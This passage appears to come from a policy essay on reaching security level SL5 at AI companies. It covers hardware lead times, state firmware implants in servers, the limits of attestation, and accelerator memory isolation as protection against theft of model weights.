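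A company can change its access rules in six months, but it can't design a new accelerator or construct a shielded building in that time, so preparing for SL5 would mean paying for much of the hardware years before it knew whether it would need it. The companies that most need SL5 may be the least willing to spend this early, because they are competing to buy as much ordinary computing power as they can.

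If a company waited, a state might already have put firmware implants in its servers, and moving those servers onto an isolated network would bring the implants along. The company would need to check or replace the firmware of every server it moved, and attestation wouldn't cover all the parts. Accelerators that deny the host access to their memory would make any missed implants much less useful for theft, but they wouldn't recover weights that the state had copied before the switch.
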